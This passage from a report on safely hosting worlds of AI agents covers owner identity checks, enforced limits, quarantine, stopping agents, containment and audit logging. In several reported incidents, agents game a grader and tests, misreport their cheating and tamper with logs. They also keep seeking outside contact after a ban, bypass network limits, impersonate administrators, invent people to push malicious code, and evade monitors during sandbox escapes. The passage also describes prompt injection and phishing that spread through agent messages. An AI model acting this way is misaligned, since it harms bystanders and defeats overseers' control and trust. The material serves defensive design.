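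The ability to edit posts was even more serious, because an attacker could put a prompt injection under a trusted agent's name without the agent's key. Researchers also cannot be sure who wrote the posts that were on Moltbook during the exposure.

According to Li, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset all the keys, and owners had to authenticate their agents again. The damage would have been limited if each agent had signed its requests with a private cryptographic key and the host had stored only the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. With this design, someone who only reads the host's database cannot impersonate an agent. A thief could still take the private key from the owner's computer, so a host should also ask the owner to confirm risky actions when the agent attempts them.

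### Tickets and pairing codes

Agent Village could be stricter because its host already knew who was coming. According to Cosmos Institute, participants first entered a one-time code to confirm their identity in the event's ticketing system. They then created a private Telegram bot and pasted its token into the setup page. The host's software started a personal agent and connected it to the bot, which sent an eight-character pairing code. Once the participant approved the code, the chat was ready.

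Every hosted agent therefore had a known owner whom the organisers could find in person. The host had set up the software, so it knew far more than Moltbook does about what was running. It knew less about agents that residents connected themselves. Anyone who wanted a second identity would have needed a second ticket.

Even so, knowing who owns an agent does not show how much influence the agent should have. Residents used their agents to create 82 AI personas, which helped distribute $10,000 of community money. Cosmos Institute concluded that such a system needs rules about identity, who is entitled to a seat and how much weight each seat carries.

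### Proof of personhood

A forum with owners around the world has no single office that can check who they are. Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many, and *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientist John Douceur that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) recommends cryptographic identifiers for agents because each one is unique without any central provider, but these don't prevent Sybil attacks, since a person can generate as many as they like.

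Proof of personhood is meant to limit how many identities each person can have without revealing names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one digital credential. When the holder joins a website, their device proves that they have a valid credential and creates a pseudonym that works only on that site. If the holder tries to open a second account there, the device produces the same pseudonym, so the site can detect the duplicate. The issuer cannot track the holder's activity, and two sites cannot link a user's accounts, even by comparing records.

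The issuer can rely on a tax number or an in-person appointment, so the system does not need biometrics. But World ID, one of Agent Village's partners, captures a person's iris with a device called the Orb and privately checks that the person has not enrolled before (*BioBind*, 2026).

The host of a world of agents would require a credential from each owner and link all of that owner's agents to the pseudonym it produces. The host could then enforce one allowance across those agents, or keep out an owner it had removed, without learning anyone's name. But the credential would not show which model an agent runs or who wrote its posts. An owner could also sell or lend the credential, although whoever used it would still be limited to that owner's single allowance.

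### IDs for agents

Personhood credentials identify people, so a host needs something else to tell agents apart. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and link to information such as the system's safety documentation, its past incidents, and any instances that it created or that created it. If an agent started spamming several forums, a forum that blocked the agent's access key would remove it only from that forum. With IDs, each forum could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could shut it down everywhere.

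An ID is useful only if others can verify it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, which encrypted connections address, or forge one in another company's name, which digital signatures address. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. To prevent this, the company running the agent has to bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's output.

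That solution assumes a company runs the agent. Many agents on Moltbook run on their owners' computers, where the owner controls the software and could attach false information. Chan and colleagues leave the details of this case to future work, but suggest a free, automated service like Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Two years later, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) found that no widely trusted issuer for agents existed. They add that a credential is hard to cancel once many independent parties accept it. The host of a single world avoids much of this difficulty because it can issue IDs itself and check every request against its own list of cancelled IDs.

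Some designers hope to rely instead on reputation, which agents earn through ratings from others. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined an agent registry that runs on several blockchains and flagged 92.6% of the ratings on one of them, Base, as coming from fake identities. Ratings that included a claimed proof of payment were no more reliable, because the registry did not check that the payment had reached the agent under review. Reputation therefore cannot replace an identity check, because it depends on one.

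### Privacy, exclusion and cost

A host that verifies owners creates a list connecting real people to everything their agents do, and Moltbook's leak shows how easily such a list can be exposed. Adler and colleagues reply that the host can hold pseudonyms and never receive the names. This protects owners, but a host that knows only a pseudonym cannot call an owner whose agent is emailing strangers, or tell an injured bystander whom to contact.

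One compromise is to store owners' names so that the host cannot read them on its own. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China that splits the link between agent and owner across two agencies, so that no single party can identify the owner. The paper acknowledges that a state can still do so by compelling both agencies to cooperate. No arrangement can provide both complete anonymity and a guaranteed way to find the owner. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and incident records can reveal an owner even when the ID contains no name.

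Every check also excludes some people, such as those who have no government document, will not let a company scan their eyes, or refuse to open an X account. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence. This loosens the limit per owner, since a person who qualifies with five issuers could obtain five credentials, but that is still far fewer than the number of email addresses the same person could create. Chan and colleagues would still admit agents that have no ID but restrict what they can do, for example by slowing their requests.

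Identity checks also burden hosts and agent owners. *Clear Human Web* cites an older objection that demands for sensitive information scare users away. In a research world, this also changes the results, because owners who agree to an identity check may differ from those who leave. The host also has to build and staff the process. At Agent Village's first workshop, the setup system was overloaded when dozens of people tried to create agents at once. Hosts can save effort by reusing existing checks, such as event tickets or digital driving licences, but strict checks for every agent would still be wasteful when many will only read or post occasionally.

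### Matching the checks to the powers

Chan and colleagues recommend IDs mainly where an AI system can make large payments or contact people. A host can apply the same principle to the whole admission process by asking for more proof as an agent gains power to harm others.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the owner must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Read public posts | Nothing | Number of requests per connection |
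| Newcomer | Post in an area that other agents do not read by default | A working email address | A small allowance per agent and a ceiling for the whole area |
| Member | Post in the main feed and message other agents | A ticket or personhood credential | One allowance shared by all the owner's agents |
| Voter | Vote, rate others or help allocate money | The same, with no second credential from another issuer | One vote per owner, however many agents |
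| Representative | Spend money or contact people outside the world | An identity that the host can recover, a signed agent ID and fresh approval for risky actions | Spending and contacts per owner |

Newcomers need the overall ceiling because one person can create any number of email addresses. That person can fill the newcomers' area with puppets, but can't flood the areas beyond it. Voters have a separate level because extra identities affect voting more than posting. A few people with two or three credentials each would barely change a busy feed, but they could decide a close vote.

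For the highest level, an owner's approval should cover a particular agent and a particular task. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) proposes a method that combines the owner's face data, the agent's ID and the limits of the task in a single token. An auditor can read the token only while checking the owner's face, so a stolen access key would not be enough. A host that does not want to handle face data could ask the owner to approve each payment on a separate device.

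Good ratings from other agents should not be enough to move an agent up a level, because one owner can run several agents that rate each other. An agent whose key leaks should move down and stay there until its owner passes the check again. The levels cover only the powers that the host grants, not the tools an agent already has on its owner's computer.

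## Limiting what agents can do, what they can reach, and how they are stopped

A host can restrict the agents it admits by adding rules to their prompts or by writing the world's software so that forbidden actions fail. Prompt rules work only if the model follows them, whereas software limits hold regardless of the model's output, provided that the software works and the agent has no other way to get the same result.

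### Prompt rules and enforced limits

Emergence World uses both. Its agents act by calling tools, and for up to 50 of its more than 120 tools, the software checks a precondition before carrying out the call. An agent can vote only when it is at the town hall, and it can accept an invitation only if one exists. Some joint activities require the other agent's consent. If a precondition fails, the software blocks the call regardless of what the agent argues.

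In a May 2026 study, Akkil and colleagues prohibited theft, violence and arson in the world's constitution, the agents' prompts and the tool descriptions, but the software would still carry out these acts. To steal credits, an agent only had to be near its victim. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke these rules in a world without other models. Agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast broke them in 4.6% of their actions when all their neighbours also ran on Grok, but in 0.4% when they shared a world with other models. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, whether a prompt rule works depends on the agent's model and its neighbours, which the host of an open world doesn't choose.

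Emergence AI's follow-up study, Emergence World 2, ran eight worlds of ten agents each and staged attacks on them. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot*, agents recognised a phishing campaign and warned one another, yet some still opened the link or ran the code they found there. One agent used the code to raise its credit balance. Checking that an agent can afford a payment doesn't limit its spending if it can edit its balance, so a host also has to protect the records its limits depend on.

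Emergence AI concluded that agents should be unable to run code from outside, pay unknown addresses or save strangers' text in their notes, so that safety does not depend on their judgement. Qubit points out that the company sells business services built on this idea. Emergence AI's evidence still supports the conclusion, because some agents correctly identified the attack before they went along with it.

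### Tools, network access and budgets

In security engineering, "least privilege" means giving a program only the access its task requires. It is the first of ten principles in the report on agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI).

The principle is hard to apply when an agent has a very general tool. Shapira and colleagues let their agents run any command on their machines, so Ash could wipe its mail setup even though it had no tool for deleting a single email. A host therefore needs to consider what an agent can do with all its tools together, and to replace general tools with narrow ones where possible. For example, an agent that only has to confirm bookings could have a tool that sends a fixed form to one address, with no access to the mailbox.

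Network access largely determines a world's permeability. The host can block the internet, allow a list of approved sites, or let agents read but not post. Reading and posting are hard to separate because many websites let any visitor edit a page or submit a form. The host can also require a person to approve agents' outgoing messages, as AI Village does for contact with strangers. These limits apply only to traffic that passes through the host's systems. If an agent runs on its owner's computer, the owner's network settings apply instead.

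Requiring approval protects people only from actions that come after the approval step. Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026) reports that before introducing two people at Agent Village, their agents exchanged information about them and discussed whether they should meet, then asked them. The owners could refuse the meeting, but the agents had already shared their information.

Spending caps set a maximum loss, although they don't prevent misuse. To enforce a cap reliably, the software has to reserve money before a task begins. Suppose ten agents share a budget with $20 left, and each checks the balance at the same moment before starting a $15 task. Every check succeeds, and the group spends $150. If the software reserves $15 for the first task, it can refuse the other nine.

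Rate caps also need to count the right thing. When Ash sent a false accusation to its whole contact list, the damage took minutes, so a limit on emails per day might have taken effect too late. A limit of five new recipients per day would have kept the accusation to five people, however many emails Ash sent. Running time also needs a limit, because some agents in the same study started background programs with no stopping point.

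### Labelling and quarantine

Prompt injection inside a world usually comes through messages from other agents. A host can label these messages, quarantine them or both. A label shows the model that a message came from another agent and not from its owner. Quarantine holds the message, or any action the agent attempts because of it, until someone approves.

Agentstown's own launcher marks other agents' claims with their source and holds them for the owner to review. It also gives the agent an approved set of mission instructions that contains nothing private, so a successful attacker has less to steal.

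A label is another prompt rule, because it works only if the model takes it into account. Quarantine is an enforced limit as long as the text stays out of the prompt, but agents can't converse much if their owners have to approve every message. A host could let agents read and answer one another freely and restrict only their consequential actions. For example, after an agent reads a stranger's message, the software could require approval before the agent makes a payment or copies the text into its long-term notes.

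The notes matter because they can outlast the attack. In the Emergence World 2 world that ran on Mistral's model, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. In the Gemini world, an agent found the attacker's link in an old message 46 hours after the campaign had ended and tried to open it again, but failed because the page was already offline. Qubit reports that none of the worlds removed the leftover material, so hosts should not expect agents on their own to clean up after an attack.

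### Reviewing a message before everyone sees it

A host can also limit how far a message spreads before anyone has checked it, so that fewer agents can repeat it.

Suppose 200 agents read each copy of a harmful message and 1% of them repeat it. Each copy then leads to 200 × 0.01 = 2 more on average. The number of new copies doubles each round, from two in the first to 1,024 in the tenth, although growth slows once most agents have seen the message. About one chain in five still dies out because, by chance, no agent repeats the first few copies.

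Now suppose the software shows every new message to at most 50 agents until a reviewer has approved it. Each copy yields 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 more, and the expected length of the whole chain is

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

On average, the chain ends at two messages, counting the original.

This cap of 50 readers works because, at a 1% repeat rate, each copy of a message needs 100 readers to keep the chain going. If 5% of readers repeat a more persuasive message, each copy yields an average of 2.5 more even with the cap, and the host would need a cap below 20. Somebody has to examine the message itself, because watching the first readers is not enough to tell whether it will spread. If none of 50 agents repeats a message, the true rate could still be almost 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), and with 200 readers each copy would then yield more than 11 others.

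Review can work even if the reviewer makes some mistakes. If a fraction *m* of the harmful copies pass review and reach all 200 readers, each copy produces an average of 0.5(1 − *m*) + 2*m* new copies, which stays below 1 as long as *m* is less than a third. This assumes that mistakes are independent, but a program that approves one copy will probably approve every identical copy. Hosts that automate review should therefore send a sample of approved messages to a person, especially messages that many agents have begun to repeat.

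People could not review everything on a large forum. Moltbook received about 32,000 posts a day in late February and early March, and spending 30 seconds on each would take 267 hours a day, the work of more than 30 full-time reviewers. With a cap, the host needs to review only the messages that reach 50 readers.

The same limit has to cover every channel agents use to share things. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind run in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the program that graded their answers. Knowledge of the flaw spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. A cap on forum posts would not have limited sharing through the library. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure, so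 the share of agents that repeat something harmful can rise as it spreads.

Emergence World strictly reviews one kind of shared item, the tools that agents write for themselves. At least 70% of voters must approve a proposed tool, then a separate agent checks the code for faults and security problems, and another agent makes a final check before the tool becomes available to everyone. The software guarantees that the review takes place, but the quality of the review depends on the language models that carry it out. Only two tools completed the process in the May study, so the process had few opportunities to fail.

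Correcting a message afterwards is a poor substitute for holding it back before delivery. In Emergence World 2, agents in the DeepSeek world took 2 hours and 45 minutes to publish a correction to a false memo that the researchers had planted. Over the next five days, agents in that world treated the memo's claim as real more than 500 times, including 56 times by the agent that had published the correction.

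### What a host can stop

Singapore AISI lists interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles, and a host can watch an agent closely without being able to stop it. The host's options depend on whose computer the agent runs on.

| The host's action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the world | All activity inside it | Agents' activity elsewhere, and the effects of messages they have already sent |
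| Freeze an account | That agent's posts, trades and votes | The owner's other agents |
| Revoke an access key | Any software that uses the key to enter the world | The agent itself, with its other accounts and tools |
| Delete a message | New readers | Copies in agents' notes and on owners' computers |
| Shut down an agent on the host's own server | The agent's process | Programs it started on other machines |

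A host cannot switch off a process on an owner's computer. If the host revokes an OpenClaw agent's key, the program still wakes every 30 minutes and can still use its owner's email. The host can ask the owner to shut the agent down or ask the model provider to suspend the account, but it depends on them to act. Moltbook could also add an instruction to stop to the file that its agents download. This might reach thousands of agents quickly, but it is only a prompt rule, and a compromised agent is the least likely to follow it.

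Failures can also spread too quickly for staff to stop them. The flaw in the DeepMind run spread to the rest of the problems in less than half an hour, and the host's staff could easily be asleep for that long. An automatic trigger could act when, say, 20 agents post the same text within ten minutes. It would be safer for the trigger to hold back only the repeated text and leave any wider pause to a person, because if it paused the whole world, anyone with 20 agents could shut it down whenever they liked.

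That person also has to understand what the agents are doing. Agents in Emergence World 2 developed jargon that outsiders found hard to follow. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* reports that 40% of messages were unclear in the Gemini world, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. Other language models produced these figures by estimating whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning, so they do not measure how many messages human readers failed to understand. In La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, Emergence AI's co-founder Satya Nitta reasonably concludes that people can see a conversation without understanding it, though shared jargon does not prove that the agents were hiding anything. Triggers based on actions, such as payments or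 connections to new websites, avoid part of this problem.

Before restarting a paused world, the host should remove the harmful text from agents' notes and old messages, or the agents may pick it up again. The host has to ask owners of participant-run agents to do the same with any notes stored on their own computers.

### Controlled mode is not containment

A world is contained if its agents cannot affect anything outside it. Running a world in controlled mode does not guarantee containment. In three incidents in 2026, agents reached outsiders even though the organisation running them had chosen them all itself.

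All the agents in one Emergence World 2 world ran on Claude Opus 4.8. While analysing their virtual economy, they decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation, although nobody had given them this task. According to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., they divided up the work, set up public channels and eventually received replies from four real people. They kept pursuing the goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt.

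The researchers eventually closed off outside contact. The agents then concluded that further work towards their goal was pointless and adopted a collective "vow of silence". Messages between them fell by about 81%, even though they had instructions to keep working. The late restriction protected outsiders but also changed the experiment, so researchers cannot treat the world before and after it as the same condition. Each world ran only once, so the episode shows that this can happen but not how often.

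The most serious case for bystanders occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing how well AI models can hack. According to the institute's report, quoted in Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used software project and invented several people to win approval for it. It also sent real people messages, some of which carried harmful files. The institute's first security alert came when the agent bypassed some network restrictions.

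When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. A host investigating such an incident cannot rely on the traces an agent leaves on other people's websites, because the agent may have altered them.

The remaining case concerns an old German-language wiki, which OpenAI's agents used as a message board while they worked on tasks. Researchers linked more than 15,000 edits to the agents, according to The Insider, and some of the agents posed as the site's administrator. A moderator started deleting pages, but the agents kept communicating. OpenAI told Reuters that it had not received the research before publication, and it disputed the description of the agents' behaviour as an attempt to hack the site. (A co-author of the research told Axios' *Researchers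 playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that the company should have reported the incident immediately.)

The moderator was in much the same position as the host of an open world. The moderator could delete pages, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

Separating agents from one another can fail too. Moody also covers an investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to the investigation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. A researcher who plans to compare separate worlds should check that they are separate before giving any of them access to a service that the others can also use.

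### Realism without real bystanders

Sealing every world completely would be safest, but agents may behave differently in a world that looks artificial. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulated habitat with a human crew and, in early trials, worked out that it was not real. The clues included equipment readings of zero at the start, clocks that counted from zero and placeholder names for the crew. One agent read program files outside its workspace. The researchers then ran the equipment for 24 simulated hours before each test, used ordinary dates and corrected other faults. After these changes, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their reports, though they may still have suspected one.

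If a new model causes less harm than an older one in the same simulated world, but also remarks more often that the situation is a test, the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Models can also often guess what a study is about. Huxiu cites a review of 576 simulations that put the rate at 65.2%.

Connecting the world to the real internet removes many of these clues, but it exposes strangers to the agents and makes the run harder to repeat. Several intermediate designs keep some of the realism.

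Researchers can record web pages in advance and have the software answer each request from the archive. Every replicate then receives the same pages, and nothing the agents do reaches a real website. However, the archive has gaps, and an agent that keeps requesting missing pages may realise that it is browsing an archive. Recorded pages also cannot react to what agents do, so if an agent posts a question on a recorded forum, no one will answer.

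Researchers can solve that problem with simulated outsiders, where another language model plays the shopkeeper, journalist or software maintainer whom the agents want to contact. Emergence AI could have studied this way how the Claude agents formed and pursued their plan for outside contact, without involving four real people. It could not have learned how real people would respond, since a model playing a stranger may be more patient or trusting than a person. The simulated outsiders' replies also vary between runs, so the researchers would need more replicates.

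Live feeds are useful when agents need current information but do not need to send anything out. Emergence World, for example, has weather and news feeds that researchers can switch off. In the May study, all five worlds received them on identical schedules, so a news story could not explain a difference between worlds. Another team could reproduce those two weeks only if someone had saved the feeds. A sensible compromise is to record a live feed during the first run and replay it in later ones. News and weather feeds expose bystanders to much less risk than web browsing does, although a news item can still carry hostile text into the agents' world.

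The best design depends on what the researchers want to know. A recorded feed is enough to study how agents react to a news story. To find out whether agents will try to deceive strangers, researchers should use simulated strangers. They should connect agents to real people only to study how people respond.

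## What to log, who may see it and how long to keep it

When an agent gets past a host's limits, somebody has to work out what it did, what led to it and whether a person was directing it. The main evidence is the world's event log. The host has to decide in advance what to record, because nobody can recover details the software didn't save.

### The layers of a log

A full log has seven layers. A host that runs the agents itself can record all of them, but it misses several when an agent runs on its owner's computer.

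| Layer | What it is for | What the host still has if the agent runs on the owner's computer |
|---|---|---|
| World state (positions, possessions, balances) | Showing what changed | Everything |
| Messages | Tracing how a claim or an injected instruction spread | Only messages sent through the world |
| Tool calls | Showing what the agent tried and what the software allowed | Only calls to the world's own tools |
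| Memory changes | Finding instructions that outlast the message that carried them | Nothing, unless the host stores the agent's notes |
| Model and prompt versions | Comparing agents and repeating their decisions | Whatever the owner reports |
| Steering by the owner | Separating the owner's choices from the agent's | Only commands given through the host's site |
| Interventions by the host | Separating the host's influence from the agents' behaviour | Everything |

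The missing layers are mostly the ones that explain why an agent acted. The host could ask owners to upload them, but an owner whose agent has harmed someone has a reason to edit the files first.

The host knows exactly what its own software sent to the agent, and it should save that too. SimAgents, for example, is a research platform where agents look for food, trade and sometimes fight on a simulated grid, and outside agents can connect to it. According to its *API Reference*, the server sends the agent an observation with its surroundings, recent events and stored memories, and the agent returns an action, its parameters and a short reason. If the host saves the observations, an investigator can establish that a hostile message reached an agent, even without knowing what the model did with it.

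The layers should also carry dates. AgentSociety2's *Storage and Result Access* describes software for simulated societies that keeps agents' states, their memories and the researchers' interventions in separate files. The software records each agent's configuration only once, when it creates the agent. In an open world, the host would need to save a new dated version of the configuration each time an owner changed an agent's model or instructions. Otherwise researchers would attribute later behaviour to the wrong model or instructions.

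### One trade as a log record

Suppose agent 17 buys five planks from agent 52 for 12 coins. A good record of this invented trade might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Event and time | No. 48,213, 14 September, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Type | Trade completed |
| Parties | Agent 17 (owner P-301) and agent 52 (owner P-118) |
| Change | Agent 17: 40 coins to 28, 0 planks to 5. Agent 52: 9 coins to 21, 8 planks to 3 |
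| Earlier events | Offer by agent 17 (48,209), acceptance by agent 52 (48,212) |
| Last input to agent 17 | Observation 48,205, including a message from agent 52 that planks would soon run out |
| Credentials | Valid access keys for both agents |
| Permission | P-301's instruction no. 3: trades of up to 20 coins |
| Agent 17's model and prompt | Reported by P-301, not checked |
| Agent 17's stated reason | "I need planks for the roof" |
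| World software | Version 2.4 |
| Fingerprints | Previous record 7c1e…, this record a94b… |

The record settles what happened, because it gives both agents' possessions before and after the trade and points to the offer and the acceptance.

It is less conclusive about authority. Agent 17's owner had allowed trades of this size, and software holding the agent's key made the offer. But the owner may never have known about this trade, which agent 52 encouraged with its warning about planks. The owner may equally have typed "buy planks now" a minute earlier on a computer the host cannot see. Listing both owners also matters, because two agents with the same owner could trade to get around a limit.

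The host can replay the trade by applying the recorded change again, without using a language model. But repeating agent 17's decision would require the same model, settings and full prompt, and the model might still produce a different decision.

### Rebuilding a world from its log

Many programs store only current values. When a value rises from 5 to 7, the 5 disappears. With event sourcing, as Phoenix explains in *Event Sourcing for Agents*, the program stores the change ("add 2") and never overwrites it. If S(t) is the state of the world after event number t, and e(t) is that event, the software can rebuild any past state by applying the rules *f* to one event after another:

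S(t) = f(S(t−1), e(t))

If agent 17 started the day with 50 coins, earned 10, spent 20 and then bought the planks for 12, the log gives a balance of 50 + 10 − 20 − 12 = 28 coins. The host can save occasional snapshots of the whole world to avoid replaying the log from the beginning every time. SimAgents' *Research Guide* gives an example with a snapshot every 100 ticks, or steps of simulated time. A program could then rebuild tick 150 by loading the snapshot from tick 100 and applying the next 50 ticks of events.

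Replaying the log can reconstruct an earlier state of the sandbox only if the log includes every change. The host also has to save the version of the rules that applied at the time, since replaying September's events with a tax introduced in October would give the wrong balances. The host needs to record random results and outside information too. Recording that an agent found three berries is safer than recording only that it searched for berries, because a repeated search might turn up a different number.

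Rebuilding the world from the log is also a way to check the live world. In Emergence World 2, an agent raised its own credit balance. A rebuild could have exposed this because the balance would no longer have matched the sum of the logged payments, unless the agent could also write to the log.

SimAgents can repeat its random events by starting from the same seed, a number that fixes their sequence, but the seed does not fix the language models' responses. Developers also retire models, so Akkil and colleagues plan to name the closest available successor to any retired model from their study. Using a successor allows a similar experiment but not an exact repetition.

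### What a hash chain can reveal

An event log is poor evidence if somebody can quietly change it. A hash chain makes changes visible by giving each record a fingerprint that also covers the previous fingerprint:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), e(t))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code, or fingerprint. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce it too. If someone changes the price of the planks from 12 coins to 2, a program that recalculates the chain will get a different fingerprint for that record and for every later one. Later fingerprints also change if someone deletes, inserts or reorders earlier records.

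However, a person who controls the whole log can make the change and then recalculate all the later fingerprints, so that the forged chain has no visible break. To limit this, the host should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation, such as a university. If it does so every hour, a forger can rewrite or remove at most the last hour of records without contradicting a deposited fingerprint.

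Even then, the chain cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. After Moltbook's leak, researchers could have used fingerprints deposited earlier to identify any posts that visitors had edited. The fingerprints would not have exposed new posts made with stolen keys, because the software would have logged those as genuine.

A chain cannot restore lost data either. SimAgents has an administrator command that resets the world and wipes its database, and its *Getting Started* describes the default administrator key as insecure. If a host forgot to replace that key, an outsider who knew it could erase the log. The deposited fingerprint would show that data was missing, but the host could restore it only from a separate copy.

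Agents may try to change the log. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs. The log should therefore be on a system the agents cannot write to directly.

### What existing worlds record

Of the platforms discussed here, Emergence World has the fullest record. Akkil and colleagues saved every action, line of dialogue, memory change, vote and tool call, and published anonymised logs. This record let them check accusations against the facts. A language model searched the log for deception and flagged 81 cases. In a typical case, an agent told others it had no credits left and asked for one, although the ledger showed it still had some.

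The researchers compared each flag with the ledger and other records. They confirmed 39, rejected 14 and could not settle 17. They set aside another 11 that belonged to experiments the agents had declared. Some of the rejected flags were true reports of theft that the model had labelled as made up. Without the ledger, the team might have reported about twice as much deception as it could confirm.

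SimAgents advertises that it "captures everything", but this covers only what happens inside the world, because an outside agent's private notes and its owner's commands never pass through the server. Researchers can export the events and rebuild any tick. In its guide, the project also asks them to publish their configuration, seeds, software version and exact model versions.

Agentstown records agents' tool calls on its server but publishes only totals, such as the number of visits, completed trades and deaths. Visitors can see how many agents make plans and how many report completing a goal, but not the plans themselves or the text of messages. Researchers need an explicit agreement to get more detailed data. These limits protect owners, but an outsider could not tell from the totals whether a popular plan was to build a bridge or to cheat a neighbour.

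Researchers who do not work with Moltbook's host can collect only what its public interface offers. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that requests up to 50 new posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day. The team estimates that it caught fewer than 10% of the 371,085 posts that agents published on 9 February. The archive keeps only the latest version of each record, so earlier scores are lost. It contains no private messages, and the team has withheld the list of which agents follow which, because the pattern could reveal that one person runs several of them.

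Comments are harder to collect than posts. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the interface returned at most 100 comments per post and that requests for more could return the same ones. A larger crawl, described in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), collected longer discussions, but they may be incomplete. Only 0.49% of the posts in that crawl had 100 or more comments, but those posts held about 62% of all comments, so a 100-comment limit can hide much of the conversation even though it affects few posts.

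An outside archive can also have gaps that researchers cannot fully explain. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examines a period in which the Observatory Archive recorded 38,166 posts but no comments. The collector had probably stopped saving comments, but without Moltbook's own records of when its service was working, the researchers could not rule out that no comments had been posted. A host that does not want to share its log could still help by publishing those records and a daily count of posts and comments.

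### Why visible reasoning is incomplete evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reliably explain the action. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

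Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Deciding to mislead another agent usually takes less thought than such problems, so a log that shows no such decision is only weak evidence that the agent didn't make one.

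Recent models are also better at leaving a subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use, but in an open world any owner could give such an instruction.

Training can have a similar effect unintentionally. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), researchers trained models to write their mathematical reasoning in the style of a persona. The models' reasoning then revealed less on other tasks, although they had not been trained to hide anything. Tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

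Reasoning text can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. The monitoring model missed 19% of the runs with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or given the number of runs. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors generally did better with the reasoning than with actions alone.

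A host can use both findings by running the monitor twice, first on the actions alone and then on the actions and the reasoning together. If the second pass can add a warning but never cancel one, the reasoning cannot cause the monitor to miss anything it would have caught from the actions alone. Running the monitor twice takes more computing and produces more false alarms.

Logging actions alone is not enough either. When the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest one without setting off the monitor's alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required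 the most complicated steps.

Asking an agent afterwards what it did is no substitute for logs. In an earlier test by the same institute, all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. When asked, they described their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

Hosts of open worlds usually have weaker evidence than the institute had. The "reasoning" an outside agent sends to SimAgents is whatever text its owner's software supplies, and Agentstown warns that an agent's public narration is not its private reasoning. A log should therefore label such text a stated reason, as the record of the trade does.

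### Keeping evidence and protecting people

Harm can appear long after its cause. In Emergence World 2, an agent tried to open an attacker's link nearly two days after receiving it. A host that deleted its message log every night could not have found out where the link came from. But the same log may contain emails from people who have never heard of the world, and the longer the host keeps them, the more a leak would expose.

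Redaction, which removes or masks sensitive details, only partly protects people's privacy. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic redaction program over 2.66 million pieces of text from Moltbook's first 12 days. It masked 13,373 items, including 3,240 apparent phone numbers, 2,176 email addresses, 140 passwords and 48 access keys. The program did not search for people's names, so a sentence about a named person's illness would remain.

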